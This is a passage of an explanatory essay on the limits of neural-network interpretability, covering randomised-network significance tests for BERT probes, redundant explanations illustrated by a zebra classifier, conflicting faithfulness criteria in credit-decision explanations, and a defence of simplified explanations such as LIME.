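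"Contrast" and "brightness minus twice the right pixel" have the same value for every picture. They describe the same property, so it makes little sense to ask which of them Model B uses.

An internal state is difficult to name when two descriptions of it agree on all the pictures a network normally receives but disagree on unusual ones. The difference may not matter for predicting the network's behaviour in one hospital, but it will matter as soon as the hospital buys a new scanner, because that changes which pictures are normal. A claim about which property a model uses should therefore include the range of pictures it covers.

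### A salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, since many methods also find convincing explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

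p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes that used BERT's internal states to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for random copies at any layer. For probes that predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

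A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the representations of single words that enter the network, and some survives random processing. The test measures how much the trained network adds. This makes it a useful check on a named direction, because a name that fits a random network equally well describes something about the data. But it can't show which of two names is right when both do better than chance.

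### Stripes or mane

The paper's deeper concern is that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. First, many predictive models can fit the same data, as when many different probes read the same property. Second, networks contain backup routes, so several parts can each produce the same answer on their own.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two neurons that copy the same input and an output that is on if either neuron is on. For instance, one neuron could detect stripes and the other an upright mane. Every zebra activates both, and no other animal activates either. The network answers "zebra" if at least one is active. An explanation is a list of the neurons that matter, and the usual test is to switch off all the others.

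| Explanation | Right answers with the rest switched off | Prediction if stripes are switched on for a cow | Prediction if the mane is switched on for a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | All | "Zebra" | Not "zebra" |
| Mane only | All | Not "zebra" | "Zebra" |
| Either one | All | "Zebra" | "Zebra" |

All three explanations pass the usual test. Choosing the simplest would rule out the correct one and leave the other two tied. Switching on one neuron at a time identifies the correct explanation, because the network answers "zebra" both times and only the "either one" explanation predicts that.

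The example also shows that a test of whether a network relies on a property has to add the property as well as remove it. Removing the stripes from a zebra doesn't change the network's answer, but adding them to a cow does. Someone who only removed properties would conclude that the network ignores both stripes and manes.

For these two reasons, the paper mainly recommends that researchers limit the kinds of explanation they allow when too many fit the data, and carry out more varied interventions when a network may have several routes. If several explanations still remain, it recommends reporting all of them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow fully. It was obvious which neurons to switch on in the small example, but in a large network a backup route may work only in certain contexts, and the paper accepts that nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

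Some researchers object that a network carries out one particular algorithm regardless of what evidence we have. The paper replies that finding that algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out.

### Three criteria with three winners

Even with a fixed set of candidate explanations, researchers may disagree about which is the most faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all of them are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations, each of which gives the four features importance scores, on three common criteria:

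- **Infidelity:** the average squared difference between the importance scores and the actual drops (lower is better).
- **Sufficiency:** how far the model's score drops if only the two top-ranked features remain (lower is better).
- **Comprehensiveness:** how far it drops if those two are removed (higher is better).

| Importance scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
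| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature on its own, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 because the features interact.

An explanation that marks two features may mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. These are different claims, and nobody can judge whether the explanation is faithful, meaning accurate, before knowing which one is meant. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the claim according to the purpose of the explanation, rather than concluding that two of the criteria are faulty.

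Their main case is a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo for telling rejected applicants the principal reasons, as US law requires. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure uses a version of SHAP that splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice that lists two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries, even though correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

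Measuring the effect of correcting one factor at a time can also be wrong. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting either one alone changes nothing. This is the same problem as with the stripes and the mane.

The analysis covers importance scores for inputs and selected parts of inputs, not internal states. But a researcher who erases concepts from a layer must also choose between testing what is enough for a decision and testing what the decision depends on. Finding which property a model relies on means testing dependence, because showing that a property is enough for a decision doesn't show that the decision depends on it.

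### Useful falsehoods

This standard for explanation may be too strict. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a simpler model such as LIME's can help people understand a network it imitates imperfectly, against the objection, shared by Rudin, that such a model can't explain the network. In the same way, the ideal gas law helps students understand something about gases, even though it falsely assumes that molecules never attract one another and take up almost no space.

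According to Fleisher, such falsehoods make a model simple enough to grasp, signal which factors make no important difference, and direct attention to the pattern of interest. LIME replaces a network with a weighted sum, greys out the parts of a picture that hardly matter, and uses only inputs close to the original. It showed that one classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies, which the developers could act on even though the network worked very differently from a weighted sum.

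The defence also applies to names. "Stripes" can be a good name for a direction that also responds weakly to spots, as long as spots have little effect on the decisions someone wants to understand.

It is too weak when the simplification may have changed the answer to the question. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, because they have more accurate equations and can measure the gas. Someone who greys out part of a picture as unimportant is assuming what they need to show. Accurate predictions aren't enough evidence either. The brightness model matches Model B's output whenever the right-hand pixel is black, but it gets the decisive property wrong.

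Fleisher defends these methods in principle but grants that successful uses may still be rare, because the methods often disagree with one another. The defence also does not extend to the reasons people are owed for how they are treated. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, low income must be what led to the refusal.
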